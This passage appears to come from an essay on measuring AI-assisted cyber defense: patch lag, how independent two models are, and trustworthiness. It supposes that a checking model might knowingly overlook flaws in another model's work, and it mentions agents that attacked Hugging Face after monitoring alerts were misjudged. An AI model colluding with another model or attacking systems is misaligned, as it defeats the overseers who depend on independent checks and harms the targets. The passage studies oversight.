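The first two have been measured reasonably well, with mixed results. The lag is a few months, and deployment often takes longer. A government that wanted to know whether its hospitals would benefit from AI-assisted defense could start by recording how many days each hospital takes to install a patch for a serious vulnerability.

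Researchers could better measure how independent two models are by counting the flaws that both miss. Suppose each model misses 20 of 100 planted flaws. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have about 4 misses in common, and if the models were effectively the same, they would have all 20 in common. A company that uses one developer's model to write its code and another's to check it would want to know this overlap. The overlap might be high because both models learned from much the same material, as Demski feared. A low overlap would be reassuring only about honest mistakes, because a model that recognized another model's work might overlook a flaw on purpose.

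Trustworthiness is the hardest to measure, and a failure there can undo the other three. An AI that sorts a company's alerts or approves its patches already has access that an intruder would have to break in to get. Monitoring the AI may not be enough, since OpenAI's staff had early alerts about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face and misjudged those alerts.
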